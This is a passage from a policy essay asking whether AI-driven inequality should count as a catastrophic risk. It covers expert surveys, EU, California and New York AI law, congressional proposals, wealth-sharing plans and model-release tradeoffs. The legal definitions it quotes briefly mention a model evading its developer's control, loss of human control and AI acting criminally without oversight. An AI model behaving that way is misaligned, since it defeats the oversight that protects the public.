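Inequality and unemployment, which the study assessed as a separate risk, was not among the five most severe risks without new measures. With new measures, it still had an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm, a higher chance than competition had. One panellist explained that inequality is "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems". Others pointed to feedback between commercial and political power, which a developer's safety team cannot fix.

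Adding the two 11% figures would be wrong because the study's definition of power centralisation includes "increased societal inequality", so the categories overlap. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the probabilities.

Concern about concentrated power extends well beyond the experts who specialise in it. Only 80 of the experts claimed expertise in power centralisation, and 66 in inequality and employment, and specialists may be unusually worried about the dangers they study. But when the researchers asked the whole panel to choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

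### How easily an economy loses $100 billion

The study counted harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or something comparable but harder to count, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, covers ten kinds of harm. The researchers told experts to rate each risk by the highest level it reached for any kind of harm, so financial loss alone could make a risk catastrophic.

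World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so the $100 billion threshold is less than a thousandth of it, or about $12.50 per person worldwide. A 1% fall in American output would cost roughly $300 billion, three times the threshold.

One panellist made this objection during the study. If a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion, which the scale would class as catastrophic. The panellist thought this could easily happen in a future that went well overall. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, although most find work again within a year.

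The study's threshold for deaths is far higher than its financial threshold. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes a million deaths equivalent to at least $10 trillion. That is a hundred times the financial threshold, and the same as the loss that Bostrom and Cirkovic considered clearly catastrophic.

The scale also does not specify whether experts should subtract one group's gains from another's losses. If workers' share of American output fell by three percentage points, about $900 billion a year would move from workers to owners, but the country's total income would stay the same. The scale describes its top level of financial loss as "economic collapse", which fits neither this shift nor a loss of $100 billion. Experts who relied on that description would have needed a far worse outcome to choose the top level than those who relied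 on the dollar figure.

The panellists' comments suggest that they interpreted the scale differently. In comments on fraud and cyberattacks, panellists put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year, a fifth of the scale's actual figure. On power centralisation, one expert described investors losing money as large companies squeezed out AI start-ups, and placed those losses one level below catastrophic. Another noted that the ten largest companies make up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A third imagined a few AI firms selling data to a government for surveillance. The 18% average does not show which outcomes the experts counted as catastrophic, so it is not an estimate of the lasting domination that worries philosophers.

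The scale has the opposite problem for discrimination, where the top level is "systemic oppression at global scale". To give biased hiring software the top rating, someone who treated it as discrimination would have to imagine worldwide oppression, while someone who added up the rejected applicants' lost wages would need a total of only $100 billion.

The researchers acknowledge many of these difficulties. In a trial of the survey, the financial threshold was $10 billion, but they raised it because cybercrime already costs more than that. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. They also write that the percentages record "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the scale could push a risk above or below 10%. A risk at 11% is especially sensitive to such changes.

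Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but these are for a disaster that kills 800 million people, a threshold too different for direct comparison. However, research on long-range forecasting shows that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasts do.

Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the nuclear or aviation industry would treat a 10% risk of catastrophe as "intolerable". That comparison is fair for an accident that kills a million people, but poor for a financial loss smaller than that of a mild recession. His colleague Peter Slattery makes a more modest claim in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, where he says the results show what experts think deserves attention now, not what will definitely happen.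 On that reading, the study is good evidence that experts take concentrated power and inequality seriously, but it is little help in judging whether either will cause a catastrophe on Bostrom and Cirkovic's scale.

### Where the MIT repository places inequality

The study took its list of risks from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database compiled from the categories other researchers had used. By the time of the study, it contained 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 narrower categories.

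MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* divides inequality between two categories. "Discrimination & toxicity" includes unfair discrimination and systems that work less well for some groups. "Socioeconomic & environmental harm" includes lost jobs, worse working conditions and wider economic gaps, along with power centralisation. Unequal access to technology has no category of its own, though the definition of power centralisation mentions people with access to powerful AI.

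The repository groups risks by subject, not by size, and has no category for catastrophes. This helps people looking for remedies, because an audit that finds racial bias in a hospital's software would not detect a fall in wages. But it makes the total harm from inequality hard to see. A woman whom biased software rejects for a job and a man who loses his job to a chatbot may both end up poor, but the repository puts their cases in different domains. The Delphi panel rated these domains separately, so it produced no estimate of their combined effect.

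### What researchers and voters think

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked more directly about "extreme income inequality" in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). In October 2023 they surveyed 118 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and 396 registered American voters. Participants used sliders to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios that might occur within "a decade or two", with impact ranging from negligible to catastrophic.

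In the inequality scenario, AI creates enormous new wealth that goes overwhelmingly to people who are already very rich, while those with few or no investments gain little or nothing, though nobody has to become poorer. A participant who, like Frankfurt, cared only about whether people have enough could rate this outcome very likely but low in impact. The survey did not define "catastrophic", so participants had to use their own standard.

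Gruetzemacher and colleagues classed the scenario as an ethical risk, along with bias and loss of privacy, and classed monopolies and mass job losses as economic risks. Their question about bias also asked about "social or income inequality", so someone who expected more discrimination but no change in incomes had no clear way to answer. They gave extreme poverty as one example of an AI-run dystopia, which they counted as an existential risk.

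Voters rated AI risks overall as both more likely and more damaging than researchers did. Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but considerably worse if they happened. Most participants therefore seem to have seen risks like inequality as more probable and less severe than the end of civilisation. The finding about researchers is less certain, because only 120 of the 8,000 the team invited agreed to take part, and those who accept such invitations may have unusual views.

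At about the same time, the research project AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, asking 2,778 AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. Katja Grace and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that 71% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI that worsens economic inequality, compared with 73% for AI that helps dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses and 86% for the spread of false information.

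People can be equally concerned about a moderate harm they think is almost certain and a terrible one they think is unlikely, so similar levels of concern don't mean that researchers consider inequality as destructive as an engineered virus. The survey by Gruetzemacher's team separates likelihood from impact, and its results suggest that researchers think roughly this way.

Both surveys date from 2023, when AI systems could do much less than they can now. More recent polls have mainly been about jobs. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. These polls show widespread worry about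 one cause of inequality, but not whether people would call the result a catastrophe or how they would weigh job losses against lower prices.

### A broad definition in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*. The Act normally presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A systemic risk must meet three conditions:

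1. It is specific to the advanced capabilities of general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market because the models reach so many people, or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
3. It can spread on a large scale through the products and services that use the models.

This definition requires neither a minimum number of deaths nor a sudden event. If thousands of companies used the same few models to replace office workers, the resulting inequality could arguably qualify. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal would not qualify, despite the harm it caused, because the tax authority's risk model did not use advanced general-purpose AI.

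In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that independent experts had drawn up. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. It names four risks that they must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Developers must also consider whether their models create other systemic risks. The code's examples include risks to economic security, discrimination and the concentration of power. A developer that concludes none of these is systemic for its model does not have to assess them further. The first draft of the code, in November 2024, put large-scale discrimination on the main list, but the drafters later moved it to the optional one.

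A developer deciding whether one of these other risks is systemic can consider how fast it could develop, whether it could set off further harm, and how hard it would be to reverse. A slow rise in inequality would look less serious on speed but more serious on reversibility. Two companies could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same risk. The Act is broad enough to cover AI-driven inequality, but whether it does so in practice depends largely on the judgement of companies that may profit from that inequality.

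The Act deals with unfair decisions mainly through a separate "high-risk" category, which covers most software for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. This category brings duties such as checking data quality and allowing human oversight. The rules apply even if the software is simple and the harm falls far short of a catastrophe.

### Death and damage in state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

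- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or criminal conduct by an AI acting without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it, including its definition of critical harm, close to California's law.

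| Definition | People harmed | Money | Required cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion in economic loss | Any event or process |
| Delphi study | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion in loss | Any form of the AI risk, within five years |
| California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | One incident involving specified behaviour by a model |
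| New York, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion in damages | A weapon of mass destruction or criminal conduct by an AI |

California's financial threshold is a hundredth of the Delphi study's, but its definition is much narrower. In the earlier example of a million engineers who each lose $100,000 in pay, the total loss is a hundred times California's threshold. It still would not qualify, because lost wages are probably not "property", a million separate dismissals are not a single incident, and replacing an employee is not one of the listed behaviours. The definition would cover an AI that stole $2 billion from savings accounts without human oversight, but it excludes wage losses that an AI causes lawfully, however large.

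Deaths can fall outside the definition in the same way. If inequality does affect mortality, the lower of the two estimates discussed earlier implies that a small AI-driven rise in inequality could cause about 50,000 extra deaths a year across a large group of countries. That is a thousand times California's threshold, but the deaths would come from ordinary causes such as heart disease and cancer, and no investigator could trace any one of them to a model.

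### Proposals in Congress

Some members of Congress have proposed broader definitions. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a federal programme to test advanced AI. Its definition of an "adverse AI incident" covers loss of control, threats to infrastructure, and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. The definition therefore groups economic harm with loss of control, although erosion, unlike most incidents, has no clear date.

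The main proposals of late 2026 focus on dangerous models. The newsletter Transformer describes three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. This liability would probably not cover most automation, because employers who replace workers with AI usually do so on purpose.

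### Why lawmakers prefer dated events

A law that places duties on developers has to concern something they can check. Before releasing a model, a company can test whether it helps a beginner make a dangerous virus, but not how thousands of employers will use the model, whether they will share the savings with their workers, or how governments will tax the profits.

The employers may also be the right people to hold responsible. One Delphi panellist compared AI developers to makers of solar cells, who do not owe coal miners new jobs. In this view, a call centre that adopts chatbots should look after its own staff, with help from unions and government. But most of the panel rated makers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all 24 risks.

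Penalties also make inequality hard to regulate as a catastrophic risk. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, so the company needs to know in advance what the law covers. That is harder to specify for inequality than for an explosion, whose victims investigators can count. Nobody could name the day on which inequality became catastrophic, and economists still disagree about whether AI has caused any of the recent slowdown in hiring. A company fined for its share of a national trend could therefore dispute every step of the calculation.

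Most of the conduct that might increase inequality is also legal, and much of it is useful. For example, a company that automates its accounting may charge customers less. Legislators who dislike the effect on incomes can change taxes, employment law or competition policy without deciding whether the software is dangerous.

Narrow laws are also easier to pass. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which also concerned mass casualties and very costly damage but placed heavier duties on developers. SB 53, which had lighter rules, became law a year later. If it had also covered inequality, many more industries would probably have opposed it.

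These are good reasons to keep inequality out of a law about testing models and reporting accidents, but regulation can also cover harm that isn't tied to a single event. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess their effects on fundamental rights, public debate and mental well-being every year, regardless of how many people are harmed. These assessments are harder for regulators to verify than a count of deaths, but they at least require platforms to gather information about slow harm.

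Laws built around incidents produce much less of that information. A developer in California normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but nobody has to report it when 10,000 companies each hire two fewer graduates. In November 2025, Senators Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report the jobs they cut or leave unfilled because of AI. The bill would have the Department of Labor count these losses, but it does not describe them as catastrophic.

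## What treating it as a catastrophic risk would change

A government that knows how many jobs AI has replaced still has to decide who should respond and how urgently. Its decision depends partly on whether it treats the resulting inequality as a catastrophe in its own right, as a risk factor for other disasters, or as a grave injustice that ordinary policy can handle.

### The three labels in practice

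| | Catastrophe in its own right | Risk factor | Grave injustice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Heads of government and international bodies, with special duties for AI developers | Finance ministries, central banks and national risk offices | Regulators, courts, tax authorities and legislatures |
| What they monitor | Sharp falls in income, extra deaths, signs that the change is becoming permanent | Public trust, attacks on courts and elections, dependence on taxes from wages | Error rates, rejection rates, pay and the labour share |
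| What triggers action | A credible forecast of severe harm across much of the world | A test showing that society could not absorb a shock | A complaint, a failed audit or a vote |
| Evidence needed | Strong evidence of how large the harm would be, though its probability could be modest | A rough estimate of the added risk, compared with other ways of reducing it | Proof of a particular wrong, or a majority in the legislature |

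No government follows this scheme exactly, but parts of it exist. Britain, for example, plans for sudden emergencies such as floods and in 2025 published a separate analysis of "chronic" risks that gradually damage the economy or society.

Suppose AI replaces two million office workers in a country with 100 million workers. A legislature that sees this as an injustice can extend unemployment insurance or raise taxes on profits. It doesn't have to prove that AI caused any particular job loss, because someone who lost a job for another reason needs an income just as much.

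If the government sees the losses as a risk factor, it will want to know whether it could cope with them during another crisis. If two million workers who each used to pay $10,000 a year in tax now each receive $20,000 in benefits, the treasury has to find $60 billion a year. Officials would check whether it could still find that money during a pandemic or a banking crisis, and would build up reserves or change the tax system if it couldn't.

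Two million lost jobs in one country would not be a global catastrophe. An international body responsible for global catastrophes would have to wait for similar losses elsewhere or act on a forecast. Governments could agree in advance to slow automation if, say, median income fell by a tenth in countries that together have half the world's people. But by then, the owners of AI might already be hard to tax.

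### Acting on risks that accumulate

Calling algorithmic inequality a catastrophic risk could attract attention and justify acting before the evidence is complete. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, discusses both the label and the problem of early action in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. The paper she is replying to counts AI as an existential threat if it could kill much of humanity or seriously threaten people's autonomy. She would also count AI as one if it could cause very low well-being. If AI systems competed with people for resources and left the average person with a bad enough life, she thinks the result could be on a par with extinction. Her argument supports calling mass deprivation a catastrophe, but it doesn't apply to a wide gap between people who all live well.

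The *precautionary principle* is roughly that decision-makers should not choose a policy with a significant chance of very serious harm. Drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Vredenburgh argues that the principle has conflicting implications when many small choices add up to a large risk.

Suppose that 10,000 companies each plan to automate some work, and each plan adds one in a million to the chance that society breaks down. The government forbids anything that adds more than one in a thousand. An official who assesses the plans one by one will approve them all, and may even favour them because each brings real benefits. But the plans together add about 1%, ten times the limit, so an official who assesses them as a group will call for caution.

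Vredenburgh doubts that politicians used to thinking about the near future will choose to look at automation as a whole. A formal classification could help by requiring someone to do so. Governments already take this approach to carbon dioxide, setting targets for entire countries because no single car changes the climate.

Accidents often prompt regulation, but slow damage may not prompt any until it is too late. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks let their cash reserves shrink for years. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules. Central banks now run *stress tests* to calculate whether each bank would survive a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants similar tests of how vulnerable societies are to AI, and says researchers still have to develop them. Social cohesion would be much harder to test than a government's budget, because nobody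 knows how much unemployment or distrust a country can survive.

She also objects to regulators who keep safety rules weak in the hope that an accident will build support for a ban, because they would be using the victims as a means to help others. The same objection would apply to a government that let unemployment rise to win support for redistribution.

### The International Panel on Inequality

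Some remedies require countries to act together, because if only one country taxes the owners of AI, they may move their investment abroad. The most advanced effort at coordination addresses inequality in general. In 2025, when South Africa held the presidency of the G20 group of major economies, South African president Cyril Ramaphosa asked the economist Joseph Stiglitz to lead an expert committee on inequality. According to Wits University's *G20 Report* (2025), the committee found that the richest 1% of people captured 41% of all new wealth between 2000 and 2024.

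According to LSE's *Establishing an International Panel on Inequality*, the committee declared an inequality emergency on a par with the climate emergency. Its main recommendation was an International Panel on Inequality, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The new panel would monitor trends, analyse causes and consequences, and assess policies, according to the United Nations' *Addressing the Global Inequality Crisis* (2026). It would only advise, so governments would still decide on any taxes or regulations.

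In February 2026, the African Union endorsed the idea of a global panel on inequality. A founding committee that includes South Africa, Spain, Brazil and Norway met in Geneva, Johannesburg and Barcelona between March and July, and in September the four governments held an event alongside the UN General Assembly. UN News' *Could a New Global Panel Defuse Inequality's 'Ticking Time Bomb'?* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres warned at the event of inequality "far beyond anything that we have seen" if a few people control the wealth and power of new technology. The panel's work would include helping all countries use and govern AI.

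By mid-October, 15 countries had backed the proposed global panel, Wee (2026) reports in *Barbados joins push for global panel to tackle inequality*. They hope the General Assembly will pass a resolution to create it before the summer of 2027. The supporters Wee names include Germany, Japan and Mexico, but not the United States or China, which together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters.

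A panel could make the evidence more reliable. In Wits University's *Why global leaders, academics support SA’s call to address wealth disparity* (2026), Imraan Valodia, a member of the Stiglitz committee, writes that the most unequal countries are seven times more likely to experience democratic erosion. That is close to the gap in Rau and Stokes's statistical model between South Africa and Sweden, which are near opposite ends of its range. A good panel would publish the figure alongside the limits of the evidence behind it.

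Better evidence doesn't guarantee action. In *What could a dedicated international panel to tackle inequality achieve?*, Batthyány and Sud (2026) conclude from climate policy that knowledge and data alone won't be enough. Since governments founded the IPCC in 1988, yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half.

Countries also disagree about the UN's role in AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that 79 countries backed a draft resolution on AI governance in a UN committee that November, while 57 voted against and 47 abstained. The United States and the European Union had objected to it. Countries may agree more easily on a panel that only assesses research than on shared rules for AI, but the panel would do less to change the distribution of income.

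### Who decides what counts

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that researchers can't draw a clean line between existential risks, lesser catastrophes and risk factors, because nobody understands society well enough to say which disasters would change humanity's long-term course. They consider it naive to ask whether something is an existential risk, and would instead ask how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction, and by what plausible routes.

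Cremer and Kemp prefer the methods of disaster researchers, who look at the hazard, people's vulnerability and exposure to it, and the response. In a pandemic, the virus is the hazard. People who can't afford to miss work are more vulnerable, and people in crowded housing are more exposed. A badly planned lockdown adds harm of its own, which Cremer and Kemp call *response risk*. Inequality affects several of these factors whether or not anyone calls it a catastrophic risk. Their approach therefore supports more research on inequality but makes that label less important.

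Cremer and Kemp also argue that the usual definitions of existential risk contain hidden values. Bostrom's original definition would count a billion years of equal and sustainable life as an existential failure if technology stopped advancing. Someone who cared more about equality than about technology would disagree. The field also depends on very rich donors. By December 2021, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity. Such donors therefore influence a field that might have to decide whether large fortunes are dangerous. The paper doesn't show that donors changed any particular conclusion.

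Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to debate proposals for reducing these risks, and a wider public to approve them. This could make the choice of priorities fairer, but the public might not class inequality as a catastrophic risk. American voters surveyed in 2023 thought that economic and ethical risks would do less damage than a collapse of civilisation.

### Emergency powers, dilution and money

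Governments can abuse the fear of a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which leaders use emergency powers to strengthen their own authority. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance and detention, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Because nuclear war could start suddenly, the country also gave its president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where leaders used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. That link could still be partly misleading, because a government may claim more powers when it knows it is badly prepared.

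Cremer and Kemp's examples mostly concern security, but leaders have also claimed special powers in the name of the poor. Venezuela's legislature repeatedly allowed President Hugo Chávez to make laws by decree. Income inequality fell for much of his presidency, while the checks on his power weakened. A leader who declared an inequality emergency could use similar powers to take over AI companies, then use their systems to stay in office. Cremer and Kemp expect democratic debate to prevent extreme measures. But if inequality erodes democracy, that debate will be less able to prevent them in places where inequality seems most urgent.

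The label could also become too broad to help anyone decide what needs unusual measures, if every large and lasting harm counts as a global catastrophe. Smoking kills more than seven million people a year, so in less than 18 months it passes Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of 10 million deaths for a global catastrophe. Governments have reduced smoking with taxes, advertising bans and warnings, without treating it as a threat to civilisation.

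Treating inequality as a catastrophic risk could also divert money from risks with clearer causes, such as engineered pandemics. The $196 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on AI risks is about two and a half cents for each person on Earth. Spending it on redistribution would achieve almost nothing, but losing it would badly damage a small research field. Large-scale redistribution would have to be funded by taxes, so it needn't compete for the same grants. Research on inequality would compete for them, and inequality would also compete with other risks for hearings and officials' time.

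### Repairing unfair decisions

Audits can address unequal treatment by decision systems, but they can't help people whose jobs no longer exist. An auditor compares how often the software rejects or misjudges people in different groups, and checks whether it is designed to predict the right outcome. After researchers found racial bias in the hospital software discussed earlier, changing what it predicted removed 84% of the gap they had measured.

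Audit laws also need enforcement. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

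Using different decision models reduces algorithmic monoculture. In the earlier example, five employers with the same model all rejected the same 3,000 of 10,000 applicants. If three of them used one model and two used another, and each model independently rejected 30% of applicants, all five would reject only about 900 people (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%). Because real models' mistakes are correlated, a regulator would have to measure how much their rejections overlap instead of counting suppliers.

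Employers could also hold a lottery among applicants with nearly equal scores. If five employers each held their own lottery, an applicant with even odds in each would have a 3% chance of being rejected by all five. Employers would lose little, because small differences in score are a poor guide to who will do the job better. The lotteries would spread rejections more evenly but wouldn't create jobs.

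### Sharing income and ownership

Taxes on capital address the shift of income from workers to owners. O'Neill and colleagues argue that if AI replaces most work, governments will need policies such as a wealth tax and a basic income to prevent rising inequality and to let people keep buying what AI produces. The economist Gabriel Zucman estimated in a 2024 report for Brazil's G20 presidency that a minimum tax of 2% a year on the wealth of about 3,000 billionaires would raise $200 billion to $250 billion. The tax would slow the growth of large fortunes but not stop it, since a fortune that earns 6% would still grow by about 4%. France's National Assembly rejected a national version in October 2025.

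Public ownership gives people a direct share of AI profits. Bernie Sanders, an American senator, argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI companies built their models on the work of millions of people without paying them. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* estimates that his proposed fund would be worth $7 trillion and plans an initial yearly dividend of 5%, or $350 billion. Split equally, that is about $1,000 per American. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982, and in 2025 each recipient also got about $1,000.

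The $7 trillion depends on current valuations, which could fall sharply. If the companies paid small dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to pay its own dividends, and it would shrink unless its remaining shares rose in value quickly enough. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, points out that Norway built its fund from oil revenue and Canada's pension fund invests workers' and employers' contributions, whereas Sanders would transfer shares from private companies. It considers the plan's legal and political prospects uncertain.

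Control of the shares is also a problem. Under the bill, the president would nominate the fund's seven commissioners from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The fund would spread income, but it could concentrate power if one party controlled both the fund and the agencies that regulate AI. Non-voting shares would reduce that danger, but the public would then have no say in how the companies behaved.

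Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a smaller version in which leading AI companies would each give 5% of their shares to American public funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). If this plan covered the same companies as the Sanders fund, the 5% stake would be worth about $700 billion, and a 5% dividend on it would pay about $100 per American. Neither plan would by itself narrow the gap between countries, because people outside the United States would not own the shares.

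A *windfall commitment* is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, gives an example in which a company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. With world output at $110 trillion, the 1% rate would start at $110 billion and the 20% rate at $1.1 trillion. A company with a yearly profit of $500 billion would owe $3.9 billion, and one with $3 trillion would owe about $390 billion.

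A company that doesn't expect to become that rich expects to give up little by making such a promise, so the promise may be easiest to obtain early. It may also be hardest to enforce when it matters most, because a company with $3 trillion in profits could be more powerful than the government trying to collect.

In October 2026, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*. Because the pledge is of shares, it doesn't depend on profits reaching a threshold. For every $1 trillion the company is worth, the pledged shares are worth $50 billion, or about $6 for each person in the world. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their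 struggle to make a profit. The pledge could still do some good, but a tax would be a more dependable way to share AI wealth because the company couldn't choose the amount.

### Shared computing power

Public computing centres address unequal access to AI by renting or lending chips to universities, small companies and public bodies that couldn't afford their own. By late 2025, India's government was offering about 38,000 AI chips at a subsidised price of around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. In California, the law that leaves inequality out of its definition of catastrophic risk also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

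Shared computing can let researchers adapt models to local languages or test commercial systems for bias. It can also reduce a country's dependence on foreign suppliers, but India's chips are still mostly foreign designs, and the largest private data centres have several times as many. It does little for workers who have lost their jobs unless it helps new employers grow.

### Wider access and easier misuse

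Spreading access to AI can conflict with preventing disasters. A model that helps a small laboratory design a vaccine might also help someone design a dangerous virus. A model that finds security flaws can help a hospital repair its computers or help criminals break into them. Restricting such models to a few companies makes misuse harder, but lets those companies charge high prices and decide who benefits, and could make a coup easier.

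Suppose publishing a powerful model would give a billion poorer people an average benefit of $20 a year, or $20 billion in total, and an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion. Publication would do more harm than good, on average, if it raised the yearly chance of the pandemic by more than 0.2 percentage points. If a dollar counted ten times as much when it went to these people, the limit would be two percentage points. But a pandemic would hurt poor people too, often more than anyone else, so their losses should get the same extra weight as their benefits.

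These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of a pandemic. The calculation still shows why people who agree about the value of equality can disagree about publishing a model. They should support publication if they think it adds a one in 10,000 chance of a pandemic, but should usually oppose it if they think it adds a one in 100 chance.

The type of access also matters. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers and lets people use it over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, check the identity of users who need sensitive features, and cut off anyone who misuses the system. At a subsidised price, this kind of access could help a teacher in Ghana almost as much as a model she could download, but the developer could also cut off the whole country. If the developer released an open-weight model instead, it could not cut off Ghana, but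 it would also lose the power to stop misuse.

Hosted access can reduce the gap in who uses AI, but open models do more to reduce the gap in who controls it. As a compromise, several governments could jointly host the strongest models, with independent auditors and strict checks on users. Poorer countries would then not depend on a single company. This would need excellent security, because each additional site gives thieves another chance to steal the models.

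Delaying publication is another option, provided governments use the time to strengthen their defences, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. Poor countries need help with this because they have the least money to spend on defences. Without that help, a policy meant to share the benefits of AI equally could leave them disproportionately harmed.

How a government classifies inequality could affect how it settles these conflicts. If a pandemic counts as a catastrophe and inequality as an ordinary injustice, officials will tend to restrict a doubtful model. If both count as catastrophes, officials will have to compare the two harms, and may publish more. Classifying inequality as a catastrophe could therefore increase the risk of misuse, a response risk of the kind Cremer and Kemp describe.

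Many useful systems don't raise the conflict. The maths tutor that teaches Ghanaian children by text message doesn't need to be able to design viruses or break into computers. Governments can spread tools like this widely while restricting the few capabilities that could kill large numbers of people. General-purpose models are harder, because the same ability to do skilled scientific and technical work makes them valuable to poor countries and dangerous if misused.
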